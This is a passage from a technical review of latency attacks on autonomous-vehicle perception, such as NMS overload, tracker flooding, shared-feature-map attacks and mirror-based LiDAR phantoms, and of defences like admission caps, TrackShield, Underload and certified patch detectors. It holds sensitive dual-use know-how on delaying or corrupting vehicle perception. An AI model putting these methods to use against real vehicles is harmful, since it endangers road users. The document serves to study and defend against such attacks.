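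A more recent attack in Gu and colleagues' survey causes less delay when it is better concealed. Its strongest version raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. With a weaker version, the detector still found 64% of them and took 24 ms, within a 33.3 ms deadline. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) reports that flipping a few stored bits can also slow NMS, so an attacker with access to the computer's memory may not need to alter images.

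### Repeating the NMS attacks on other hardware

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) used their evaluation framework, EVADE, to test four published latency attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. They concluded that the attacks did not produce the claimed delays and that, in their current form, such attacks are "just fantasy".

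There is strong evidence that these attacks transfer poorly between detectors and datasets. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, an attack built for one YOLO version or size did not work on another. Patterns designed to work on any frame failed when the researchers switched datasets, even from one set of driving images to another. An attacker would therefore need to know the exact detector and have images resembling the victim's. The attacks still worked after the detector was converted to other file formats.

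Monteuuis and colleagues inferred the effect on timing indirectly, by measuring NMS on artificial sets of boxes on each platform and comparing the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 ms. With NMS on a GPU, the detectors could not produce enough candidates to exceed these budgets. On a CPU, YOLOv5's candidates could push NMS to 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's lower maximum number of candidates kept it under 500 ms.

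These budgets are generous for driving. An attack that adds 80 ms could stay within a 100 ms budget and still make every frame miss a 33.3 ms deadline. In the driving tests described earlier, collisions rose sharply at 150 ms of added delay. The GPU finding is also hard to reconcile with the 127 and 213 ms that Chen and colleagues reported on a Jetson. Different hardware and NMS settings could explain the gap, which is why Gu and colleagues treat a reported slowdown as valid only for the attack, detector and configuration tested. EVADE still casts serious doubt on claims that one pattern could slow many kinds of car. It did not time trackers, which became the main target of later attacks.

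### Overloading the tracker

SlowTrack, an attack designed by Ma and colleagues, exploits the tracker's memory by creating false detections that make it start new tracks while it still stores old ones. Across four camera pipelines, the attack slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole pipeline by 28.4, according to Gu and colleagues' survey. The whole-pipeline slowdown was 2.9 times what earlier attacks achieved.

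They also ran the attack in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The paper's abstract gives a crash rate of about 95%, but its introduction gives 70%. Both give about 30% for earlier attacks. Either figure suggests that delay can cause crashes in simulation, but with only two scenarios tested, it is little evidence of how often a real car would crash.

Later measurements in the survey show a smaller slowdown. On a Jetson AGX Orin with the tracker ByteTrack, SlowTrack raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms. This 43-fold slowdown is about a tenth of the original average, but tracking still took more than four times the 33.3 ms budget. Tracking accuracy fell from 57.2 to 1.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so a monitor that could measure accuracy would have detected the drop.

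SlowTrack altered digital images, whereas *SlowPerception* (2024) projected a pattern into the physical scene and filmed it from the viewpoint of a passing car. Processing the videos took an average of 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 stored tracks, and the tracker accounted for 99% of the delay. A real camera recorded the projected light, but the 97% collision rate came from a simulator.

Several newer detectors need no NMS because they are trained to produce one box per object. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks could still delay perception with three such detectors: small versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and RT-DETR, which uses a different type of network. Each always evaluates the same number of possible boxes, 8,400 for the YOLO models and 300 for RT-DETR. On a Jetson AGX Orin, with recordings from real roads, detector time under attack stayed between 0.99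 and 1.01 times normal, but the false detections slowed the tracker.

The main test allowed each colour value in a pixel, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8, and a stress test allowed changes of up to 32. In the main test with ByteTrack, the combined time for detection and tracking rose to 1.09 times normal for RT-DETR, 1.18 for YOLO26 and 1.47 for YOLOv10, but no frame missed its 33 ms deadline. The results for YOLOv10 depended heavily on the tracker.

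| Tracker used with YOLOv10 | Slowdown, changes up to 8 | Deadlines missed | Slowdown, changes up to 32 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, with camera-motion correction | 1.14 | 12% | 3.30 | 100% |

BoT-SORT had the smallest relative slowdown in both tests, but it was the only one of these trackers to miss deadlines in the milder test. Its correction for camera motion takes about 12 to 21 ms regardless of what is in the scene. This makes the attack's delay a smaller share of the total running time, but it also uses up most of the spare time before each deadline. Even at the weakest setting, where the attack had almost no effect, BoT-SORT missed 7% of its deadlines.

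The 1.09 to 1.47 range comes from one set of runs. In other runs at the same nominal strength, RT-DETR with ByteTrack slowed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.22. The attacker knew the detector and altered pixels after they had left the camera, which would require access to the camera's software or a way to inject light into the sensor. Many of the false objects were items such as chairs and umbrellas. A pipeline that discards irrelevant classes before tracking would remove some of the false objects, though an attacker might then restrict them to cars and pedestrians.

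### When a slow stage makes the result late

Factors as different as SlowTrack's 453.8 and 28.4 can describe the same attack, because the rest of the pipeline runs at normal speed. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it a times slower, the whole pipeline becomes slower by a factor of

1 + f(a − 1)

Rearranged, SlowTrack's two averages give f = 27.4/452.8, or about 6%. The figure is rough, because both averages cover several different pipelines.

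*TrackFlood* provides a cleaner comparison because it runs the same tracker, ByteTrack, behind two detectors. In one set of runs, the attack made ByteTrack take 2.22 times as long with RT-DETR but only 1.59 times as long with YOLOv10. Total time rose by almost the same proportion in both cases, to 1.22 and 1.24 times normal. The formula implies that tracking normally took about 18% of the total time with RT-DETR, the slower detector, and 41% with YOLOv10. A faster detector leaves more slack, but the same slowdown in tracking then increases total time by a larger proportion.

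The same formula shows how much an attacker must slow a stage before a result is late. If T is the normal total time and D the deadline, then

a > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

The earlier time budget had a 17 ms detector, a 3 ms tracker and a deadline of 33.3 ms. To make the system miss that deadline, an attack must slow the tracker by a factor of more than 5.4. Adding a 10 ms defence against wrong detections raises the total from 20 ms to 30 ms, and a factor of about 2.1 is then enough. In *TrackFlood*'s milder test, the attack slowed ByteTrack by a factor of 2.04, just below that threshold, and OC-SORT by 2.91, well above it. A defence against wrong detections can therefore make perception easier to delay, even if the defence always takes the same time.

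The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. If the detector runs on the GPU while the tracker works on the previous frame on the CPU, the slower of the two sets the frame rate. In the same example, the tracker could slow from 3 ms to 15 ms without lowering the frame rate, but each result would arrive 12 ms later. The frame rate would fall only once tracking took longer than the detector's 17 ms.

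Even a small overrun adds up if it affects every frame. If each frame takes 41.4 ms against a 33.3 ms budget, the results fall about a quarter of a second further behind after 30 frames, unless the program skips some.

### Delaying a car through a shared message

CP-FREEZER, by Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to collaborative perception. A vehicle with valid credentials alters the feature map it shares. When the ego vehicle merges this map with the others, the shared detector produces many small, widely spaced boxes, few of which NMS can remove.

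The researchers tested four models for merging feature maps. The results below come from their test vehicle's computer, which has an RTX 2080 Super graphics processor.

| Fusion model | Average candidate boxes, normal → attacked | Normal time per frame | Attacked time per frame | Average increase, as a multiple of normal time | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 44 → 1,236 | 39 ms | 2.98 s | 89 | 99.6% |
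| CoAlign | 47 → 1,603 | 50 ms | 4.08 s | 91 | 100% |
| V2VAM | 21 → 340 | 42 ms | 1.01 s | 23 | 15.3% |
| Where2comm | 19 → 506 | 51 ms | 2.25 s | 47 | 96.9% |

Only CoAlign showed all three of the paper's headline results: a slowdown of more than 90 times, more than 3 seconds per frame and an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a frame took longer than 1.5 seconds, a threshold they took from research on collision times. V2VAM looks fairly safe by this measure, but its average of 1 second per frame is ten times the interval between frames at ten frames a second. On a much faster graphics processor, the RTX 4090, the averages fell to between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds, still far too slow for driving.

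These delays are surprisingly long for so few boxes. The software's default limit of 1,000 candidates allows at most 499,500 pairwise comparisons. If NMS caused all the extra time, CP-FREEZER's comparisons took 6 to 8 microseconds each with AttFusion and CoAlign. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the weaker Jetson NX, NMS compared around 200 million pairs in about 0.2 seconds, or roughly a nanosecond per pair, which is several thousand times faster.

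Part of the difference arises because LiDAR boxes can point in any direction, and computing the overlap of two rotated rectangles takes more arithmetic than for two upright ones. But even if each pair took a hundred times as long as in Chen and colleagues' work, 1,000 boxes would take only about 50 ms. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the research software carries out NMS. Wang and colleagues do not state whether it ran on the CPU or the GPU. The delays suggest that it handles boxes one at a time, because CoAlign's added delay was only about four times V2VAM's. If the delay grew in proportion to the number of pairs, it would have been nearly nine times V2VAM's.

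A faster NMS program might therefore cut the delay from several seconds to tens of milliseconds. That would still roughly double the normal time per frame and could use up the slack. EVADE tested only camera detectors, and nobody has yet reported the same experiment on CP-FREEZER with an optimised NMS program. That experiment would show how much of the slowdown is due to the attack rather than the NMS program.

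It is also uncertain whether an attacker could prepare and send the message quickly enough. The attacker uses the victim's feature map from the previous frame and estimates how the view has changed since. Without this estimate, the average increase for Where2comm fell from 48 times normal to 0.7 times. In radio tests by Wu and colleagues, a single compressed message took 298 ms, or about three frames, to arrive. Wang and colleagues report 50 ms of computing per iteration and use ten optimisation steps. If each step counts as an iteration, preparing one message takes half a second, and the victim's view changes further in that time.

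CP-FREEZER also cuts detection accuracy (mAP@0.5) to 0 for all four models. Wang and colleagues tried to restore it with ROBOSAC, a defence that finds malicious senders by running detection repeatedly with different groups of participants. This brought mAP back to between 71 and 77, but every run that included the attacker's message was slow. For AttFusion on the RTX 4090, the average slowdown rose from 81 to 778 times, so a single frame would take more than ten seconds.

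## Limiting the work an input can cause

A latency attack gives some stage of perception far more items, such as bounding boxes, to process than usual, so the most direct defence is to limit their number. The program only has to count the items, so the limit holds whatever pattern the attacker uses. But the limit saves no time if it is in the wrong place, and it discards real objects if it is too low.

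### Limits before and after NMS

An admission cap limits how many items enter a compute-intensive stage, and therefore how much work is done there. An emission cap limits how many items leave the stage, usually after the work is done. The object-detection software from Ultralytics, the company behind several versions of YOLO, uses both. For each image, it discards low-confidence candidate boxes and, if more than 30,000 remain, keeps the 30,000 with the highest scores. It then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS) on these and outputs at most 300 of the boxes that remain.

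Only the limit of 30,000 could shorten NMS, but YOLOv5 produces at most 25,200 candidates at the standard image size, so it never reaches that limit. The limit of 300 applies only after the comparisons are done. If all 25,200 candidates reach NMS and none of them overlap, the program compares 317 million pairs and then discards 24,900 boxes. Lowering the final limit to 10 would discard more boxes but would not reduce the number of comparisons.

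Lowering the admission cap reduces the number of comparisons. Software from Roboflow, another computer-vision company, admits up to 3,000 candidates by default. That allows at most 4.5 million pairs, about a seventieth of YOLOv5's maximum.

Ultralytics also sets a time limit on NMS, 2.05 seconds for a single image, but the program checks the time only after it finishes an image, so the limit cannot interrupt a slow one. If the program processes images from several cameras as a batch and exceeds the limit, it skips the remaining images and reports no objects for those cameras.

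Capping the number of output boxes would save work if NMS stopped as soon as it reached the cap. Finding 300 boxes to keep among 25,200 sorted candidates would then take at most about 7.6 million comparisons. But according to the latency-attack survey by Gu and colleagues, the routine that Ultralytics normally uses computes the full list of boxes to keep before shortening it.

The position of the cap also affects how to interpret a result from *Latency NMS Attacks*, which tested lowering the final limit from 300 to 10 as a defence. Under four attacks, the number of boxes leaving NMS fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 without an attack. According to the survey, this count could not have exceeded 10, so it is not evidence that NMS ran faster. The lower limit does help the tracker, which receives fewer new detections per frame.

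### How many boxes the hardware can handle

Capping the number of boxes guarantees that processing meets its deadline only if engineers know how long that many boxes take on their hardware. The CP-FREEZER attack caused delays of several seconds in software that capped candidate boxes at 1,000 by default.

*Can't Slow me Down* calculates the number of boxes a computer can handle, as part of a defence called Underload. NMS just meets the deadline when

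αC²/S + βC/B = T − T_backbone

Here C is the number of candidate boxes, S is the speed at which the graphics processor computes overlaps, and B is the memory bandwidth between that processor and the CPU. T is the deadline, T_backbone is the time the network needs before NMS starts, and α and β are constants found by measurement. The C² term is the time spent comparing boxes, which dominates on small embedded processors. The other term is the time spent moving data, which matters more on fast desktop processors.

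This is a quadratic equation in C, and its positive solution is

C = (S/2α) × [√(β²/B² + 4α(T − T_backbone)/S) − β/B]

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the final −β/B and has a minus sign under the root where there should be a plus. With that formula, a later deadline would allow fewer boxes, and a late enough deadline would put a negative number under the root.

For example, suppose α/S is 1 nanosecond, β/B is 1 microsecond, and NMS has the 13.3 ms of slack from the earlier time budget. The correct limit is about 3,180 boxes, which take 10.1 ms to compare and 3.2 ms to move. The printed formula has no real solution for these values. Doubling the available time to 26.6 ms raises the limit only to about 4,680 boxes.

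### Training a detector to produce fewer phantom boxes

Underload uses this number as a training target and leaves the NMS program unchanged. It relies on adversarial training: at each step, the training program alters an image so that the network makes mistakes, then adjusts the network's weights so that it gives the right answer on the altered image. The designers had to choose which mistakes to provoke and in which part of the image.

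They chose to increase errors about whether a box contains anything. YOLOv5 gives each candidate box an objectness score c between 0 and 1. The objectness loss, a measure of error that training reduces, is −log(1 − c) for a box on empty background and −log(c) for a box on a real object. If an alteration raises the score of an empty patch of road from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss for that box rises from 0.11 to 2.30. Searching for alterations that increase this loss therefore finds ones that create phantom boxes.

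The researchers checked that these alterations resemble a real latency attack by measuring the cosine similarity between the network's outputs under both, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. For the objectness loss, most similarities with the Overload attack were between 0.875 and 0.95. For the loss that measures wrong labels, they were between 0 and 0.2.

Latency attacks tend to fill the background with phantoms first, because creating a phantom there takes a smaller change than adding one on top of a real object. Underload therefore mainly alters the background and masks each labelled object to protect it. Larger masks improve clean accuracy but let more phantoms through. The training program adjusts the mask size between rounds and stops when the average number of boxes during an attack reaches the hardware limit.

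The target is an average, so a single frame can still exceed it. Underload makes a very large number of boxes less likely, but only an admission cap can rule it out.

In the researchers' timing tests on a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. In a separate test on the older Jetson Xavier NX, the small version of YOLOv5 took 30.8 ms normally, 418.5 ms under attack, and 31.0 ms under the same attack with Underload.

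The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the images. The scores below are mAP@0.5 for the small YOLOv5.

| Images | Clean accuracy: standard → Underload | Accuracy under the Overload attack: standard → Underload |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, general photographs | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| MS COCO, general photographs | 51.3 → 43.6 | 7.9 → 36.7 |
| BDD, driving scenes | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

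The loss is 16.1 points on driving scenes, almost a third of the detector's accuracy, compared with the 4.4 points on PASCAL VOC highlighted in the paper's discussion. A likely reason is that distant cars and pedestrians cover few pixels and can look much like background, so training that weakens the response to background patterns also weakens the response to them. The focus on background also brings little benefit on driving scenes, where Underload scores only 0.6 points higher than an older form of adversarial training on clean images, compared with 11 points higher on PASCAL VOC.

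On driving scenes, Underload loses 16.1 points of mAP on ordinary frames and gains 21.8 on attacked ones. By a rough calculation, the gains offset the losses when about 42% of frames are under attack. On PASCAL VOC, the figure is about 8%. The calculation treats mAP as an average over frames, which it is not, and ignores any time saved. Still, few cars are likely to be attacked on two frames out of five. Using the hardened detector only when there are signs of an attack would avoid most of the loss on ordinary frames.

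For newer detectors, saving time is a weaker reason to use Underload. On the Orin NX, the attack slowed the small YOLOv8 only from 18.2 to 21.7 ms. Underload removed this delay, but in the accuracy tests it lowered the model's score on unattacked driving scenes from 53.4 to 39.3. Its main benefit for this detector was better accuracy under attack, where the score rose from 5.7 to 36.0.

### A cap between the detector and the tracker

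Attacks on the tracker call for a limit later in the pipeline. In the TrackFlood study, Gu and colleagues placed an admission layer between the detector and the tracker. The layer admits only the detections with the highest confidence scores, up to a fixed number per frame. Another version divides the image into a grid and admits at most three detections from each cell, because an attacker can create more tracks by spreading phantom detections across the image.

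They tested the layer with the ByteTrack tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin, under the milder of their two attacks. Detection retention is the share of detections that the layer admits when there is no attack.

| Detector and cap | Detections admitted per ordinary frame | Detection retention | Time under attack, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, no cap | 22.8 | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR, 40 per frame | 22.1 | 97% | 1.07 |
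| RT-DETR, 20 per frame | 16.0 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR, 10 per frame | 9.6 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR, 3 per grid cell | 7.4 | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26, no cap | 6.0 | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26, 10 per frame | 5.7 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26, 5 per frame | 4.0 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26, 3 per grid cell | 5.3 | 88% | 1.09 |

For RT-DETR, a cap of 10 removes nearly all the delay but discards 58% of ordinary detections. The delay was already harmless, since 99% of frames in the main test at the same attack strength finished within 21 ms, and the deadline was 33 ms. Against this attack, such a tight cap does more harm than the delay, because it saves a millisecond or two that the vehicle did not need and loses detections on every drive.

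Retention probably overstates the harm from the cap, because it counts detections without checking whether they are correct. RT-DETR outputs almost four times as many detections as YOLO26 on the same frames, and some of the extra ones may be wrong or irrelevant to driving. The researchers did not measure average precision or tracking accuracy with the cap in place, so the number of real cars and pedestrians lost is unknown.

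A looser cap of 40 detections per frame makes more sense. It keeps 97% of RT-DETR's detections but barely changes the result of the mild attack, which produced only about 37 detections per frame. The stronger attack drove YOLOv10 to 238 detections per frame, and a cap of 40 would stop about five sixths of those from reaching the tracker. The researchers did not test the layer against the stronger attack, where it would be most useful.

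With a 30-frame memory, the tracker can still accumulate roughly 300 tracks under a cap of 10 and 1,200 under a cap of 40.

### Caps and pruning inside the tracker

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) moves the limits inside the tracker to deal with this accumulation. ByteTrack matches detections to tracks in three rounds. It starts with high-confidence detections, then uses weaker ones to continue unmatched tracks, and finally handles new tracks that still need confirmation. TrackShield caps the number of both tracks and detections before each round.

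The researchers set each cap just above the 99th percentile of ordinary frames. For their main test video, the caps were 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker can then compare at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame. Without caps, matching SlowTrack's average of 1,678 stored tracks against the 500 detections the pipeline allows per frame could produce about 839,000 pairs.

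TrackShield also has a monitor that learns the normal level of six quantities, such as the number of stored tracks and the share of detections that find a match, and gives each frame an anomaly score. The monitor uses counts instead of processing times, so a processor slowed by overheating does not trigger it. After one abnormal frame, TrackShield admits at most 15 new tracks per frame. If three of the last five frames are abnormal, it also deletes tracks that meet at least two of these conditions: less than three frames old, fewer than two matches, and confidence below 0.3.

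On a Jetson AGX Orin, each part of the design helped, but only the full design met nearly all deadlines. The researchers used a 50 ms deadline because the detector alone took more than 33 ms on most frames.

| Condition | Average stored tracks | Tracking time | 99th percentile, whole pipeline | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
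| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

With caps alone, tracks excluded from matching stay in memory, and many never expire in this version of ByteTrack. The tracker still predicts their positions and updates their records, and the caps do not limit the time this takes.

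Without an attack, TrackShield adds about 1 ms per frame and lowers tracking accuracy (MOTA) from 57.6 to 56.5. MOTA starts at 100 and subtracts points for missed objects, false objects and switched identities. The loss is this small only if the monitor is carefully tuned. Lowering its threshold from 6 to 4, which makes it more sensitive, cut accuracy on ordinary video to 17.4. A new track is young and has few matches, so while pruning is active, it deletes every new track and no new pedestrian can enter the list.

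Under attack, the full version keeps the tracker fast, but it misses almost every pedestrian. In a replay of the same video, it missed 12,047 of 12,075 labelled pedestrian boxes. The undefended tracker missed 8,263 and also reported 189,508 false ones. Pruning is not the only cause of the misses. A gentler pruning rule that spared new tracks still missed more than 95% of the boxes, because the attack had already filled the detector's output with false detections.

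TrackShield argues that a timely but degraded result gives the vehicle's fallback systems a chance to react, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves the planner working with old information. That holds only if the planner also receives a signal that the result is degraded, because an almost empty list of objects that arrives on time otherwise looks like an empty road.

The caps also limit only the work that comes after them. The researchers added a version of TrackShield to BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that runs a second neural network on each detection to recognise objects by appearance. This cut tracking time under attack from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds per frame. Nearly all the remaining time went to the second network, which processes detections before they reach the caps. A cap placed before the tracker, like TrackFlood's, would limit that network's work too.

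### Fixed-time NMS and detectors without NMS

Another proposal is to make NMS take the same time for every image. The program could pad the list of candidates with empty boxes to a fixed length and always compare every pair. An attacker could then neither slow it down nor learn anything about the detector's output by timing it.

Fixed-time NMS makes every frame take as long as the worst one. At the roughly 1 nanosecond per pair implied by the Overload measurements, comparing all 25,200 possible YOLOv5 candidates would take 317 ms on every frame. With the list limited to 3,000 candidates, it would take 4.5 ms. Fixed-time NMS is therefore practical only with an admission cap. Since a cap already limits the running time of ordinary NMS, the only added benefit is protection against timing leaks. That protection would be incomplete, because memory access and other programs still affect the running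 time. No measurements on a vehicle computer are available. According to Gu and colleagues, the code released with the proposal implements the timing attack but not fixed-time NMS.

Detectors without NMS remove the cause of the problem. *Can't Slow me Down* tested two such detectors on images with up to 100 objects and found little change in running time. The paper's 2025 judgment that these designs were far too slow for small vehicle computers is out of date. In the TrackFlood tests, a small YOLO26 with ByteTrack processed 99% of frames within 7 ms on an AGX Orin, even under the milder attack.

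The tracker remains vulnerable, as the TrackFlood attack showed. For models without NMS, the Ultralytics software filters detections only by confidence and class and passes on up to 300 per frame, so the pipeline still needs a cap at or inside the tracker.

### A crossing with sixty pedestrians

A crowded crossing tests whether a cap is high enough for the real objects in a scene. Suppose sixty people are crossing in front of the car and the detector finds all of them.

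A cap on candidates before NMS causes no trouble. If each person produces 20 overlapping candidates, a generous estimate, NMS receives 1,200 boxes. Roboflow's default cap of 3,000 admits them all but still blocks most of the candidates in a strong attack. The cap has almost no downside, so it is worth having even though *Latency NMS Attacks* casts doubt on how well the attacks work outside the laboratory.

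Caps after NMS are riskier, because by then each person has a single box. Lowering the Ultralytics limit to 10 would discard 50 of the 60 people, and so would the tightest TrackFlood cap for RT-DETR. A cap of 40 would still discard 20. The grid version would do badly because the crowd is concentrated in one part of the image. If the crossing covered eight cells, it would keep at most 24 people.

The people left out would be those with the lowest confidence scores, who are not necessarily in less danger. For example, a child half hidden by an adult may get a low score while standing closest to the car.

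With the caps from its main test, TrackShield would admit only 20 of the sixty detections to the first round of matching and discard the rest for that frame. It could also start at most four new tracks per frame, and none if the sudden crowd triggered pruning. The researchers calibrated the caps on ordinary frames from the same video they used for testing, but on the road there is no way to tell in advance how crowded the next street will be.

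One of their own videos comes close to this case. It shows a busy scene in which the tracker normally stores 41.5 tracks on average. The attack barely worked, raising the average to 50.2 and total time by 6%. But TrackShield cut the stored tracks to 4, so the defence was far more disruptive than the delay it prevented.

The caps could be much looser and still stop the worst attacks. A limit of 100 tracks and 100 detections would leave room for all sixty pedestrians and allow at most 10,000 pairs, about 1% of the 839,000 possible under SlowTrack. The cap should be higher than the number of objects in the most crowded scene the car is likely to meet, and lower than the number that would make it miss its deadline. If no cap meets both conditions, engineers need a faster tracker or computer.

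### Phantoms that outrank real objects

Even a generous cap can fail if the attacker controls which detections it keeps. Suppose the sixty pedestrians have confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and an attack adds 200 phantoms with scores of 0.95. A cap that keeps the 100 highest scores admits 100 phantoms and no pedestrians. The tracker finishes on time, but every object in its list is false, so the attack compromises integrity instead of availability. Without the cap, the list would have included the pedestrians but might have arrived too late to use.

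TrackFlood acknowledges this weakness and does not test an attacker who knows about the cap. TrackShield's results suggest the danger is real. In those tests, the SlowTrack code raised the confidence of false boxes without taking the defence into account, and the defended tracker still lost nearly every pedestrian.

Changing the order of admission only partly helps. A grid stops phantoms in the sky from displacing people on the crossing, but the attacker can also put phantoms on the crossing, and the grid performs badly with crowds. Reserving places for pedestrians protects them from false chairs and umbrellas, but not from false pedestrians. TrackShield gives priority to tracks with a long history, which a new phantom lacks, but it still ranks detections by confidence, so a long-standing track may be left without a matching detection.

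Adversarial training could complement a cap by lowering the scores of phantoms, so that fewer of them displace real objects from the list. The cap would guarantee the time limit. No published test has combined Underload with an admission cap, and the combination would still have Underload's 16-point loss on driving scenes.

A cap can also raise an alarm when it discards something. In the replayed video, TrackShield's caps discarded tracks or detections on every attacked frame, but also on 11% of ordinary ones. At 30 frames a second, that is about three false alarms every second, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. A long unbroken run would be stronger evidence, though a large crowd could also cause one.

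## Running costly sensor defences only when needed

Limiting the number of boxes and tracks keeps perception on time, but it does not stop the detector from missing a pedestrian. Defences against such errors often run the detector many times, and the most thorough ones are far too slow to run on every frame. Several recent designs therefore run a fast detector by default and start a slower, more robust one only when something looks wrong.

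### Patches and phantom returns

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead a neural network. Placed on or near a stop sign, it can make a detector miss the sign while people still see it clearly. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached a patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. It defeated an unprotected detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres.

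Most earlier attacks that added false points to LiDAR data needed lasers timed to match the sensor, but Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors. A roadside mirror deflects a laser pulse onto a real surface, and the light returns by the same route. The LiDAR calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 8 metres away and the surface is 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a point 12 metres away, behind the mirror. The researchers used about $60 worth of mirror tiles to create phantom obstacles that made a real vehicle running Autoware brake. A mirror can also hide a real object by deflecting pulses away from it.

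### Running the detector on 121 copies of a frame

A certified patch defence mathematically guarantees that some objects will remain detectable. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a patch cannot affect the detector if a mask covers all of it. The defender does not know the patch's location or size, so the program tries many masks. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, one with each side blacked out, and runs the detector on both, for a total of 4k masked copies. If a line misses the patch, one of its two copies contains no trace of the patch. An ordinary detector can find the object in that copy if enough of the object is visible.

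At the default of k = 30, the program runs the detector on 120 masked copies and the original frame. With the 17 ms detector from the earlier time budget, that would take 121 × 17 ms, or about 2.06 seconds, against a deadline of 33.3 ms. In AdROD's tests, Wu and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller slowdown of 96.6 times the unprotected detector's time, which would be 1.64 seconds here. A car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres in that time. Several processors can share the copies, and Xiang and colleagues report 40 ms per frame with eight GPUs and other optimisations. That still misses the deadline, and eight GPUs need far more power than most vehicle computers can draw.

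The program then removes duplicates. It discards a box from a masked copy if a box with the same label in the original frame covers more than 60% of its area. It merges the remaining boxes where they overlap and adds them to the output. AP@0.5 on ordinary images falls only slightly, from 94.3 to 92.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on MS COCO.

The certificate applies to one labelled object in one image and to a stated set of patches, such as a single square patch covering 1% of the pixels. For any pattern on such a patch, in any permitted position, it guarantees that the output will include a box that has the right label and overlaps the object. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. To issue the certificate, a test program goes through every permitted position of the patch. For each one, it looks for a masked copy that hides the whole patch and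 in which the detector finds a box M satisfying

(0.6 × area of M − area of M outside the object) / area of the object > T

T is the share of the object that the final output must cover. The factor of 0.6 allows for the attacker adding a false box to the original frame so that M is deleted as a duplicate. Suppose the object has an area of 100 units, and M covers half of it and nothing outside it. Any box that causes M to be deleted must cover more than 30 units of the object, so the guarantee holds for any T up to 0.3.

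The main results use T = 0, so a box that touches one corner of a pedestrian satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also sets no upper limit on the size of the box, which could cover the whole image. Engineers can issue a certificate only for labelled test images, because they need to know where the object really is. On the road, the car runs the same detector but can't tell which objects the guarantee covers.

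The table gives the share of labelled objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image. It includes *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier certified defence that raises an alarm instead of recovering the hidden object.

| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker: VOC | ObjectSeeker: COCO | DetectorGuard: VOC | DetectorGuard: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% | 32.7% | 13.7% |
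| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% | 25.1% | 8.0% |
| Overlapping the object | 18.0% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 3.0% |

The bottom row matters most for traffic signs, because an attacker can stick a patch directly on the sign. The low figure for COCO is partly unavoidable, since 47% of its objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely. Objects without a certificate may still be detected during a real attack, but AdROD's tests are not encouraging. When Wu and colleagues digitally added one type of patch to stop signs, ObjectSeeker lowered the attack's success rate only from 73% to 65%, and it gave no protection for cars.

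A second patch makes the problem much harder. The program must then combine masks in pairs, and 40 masks give up to 820 combinations. In a small test with two patches, each half the size of the single patch, only 5.1% of objects received a certificate when the patches could overlap them.

### Switching detectors without missing deadlines

*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) describes a system that runs a certified detector only during an attack and otherwise uses a fast detector with little protection. When the system detects an attack, a program called the transition manager switches to the certified detector and handles the tasks already in progress.

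The idea comes from mixed-criticality scheduling. In its classic form, each important task has two time estimates, one ordinary and one pessimistic. All tasks run as long as the important ones finish within their ordinary estimates. If one of them overruns, the scheduler drops or slows the less important tasks to make room. In ARES, a detected attack triggers the switch, rather than an overrun.

For example, suppose a front-camera detector takes 10 ms, a parking-camera detector 20 ms and tracking 10 ms, and each runs every 50 ms. Together they use 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the processor's time. Replacing the front-camera detector with a robust one that takes 35 ms would raise the total to 1.3, which is more than the processor can provide. Suspending the parking-camera detector would lower it to 0.9.

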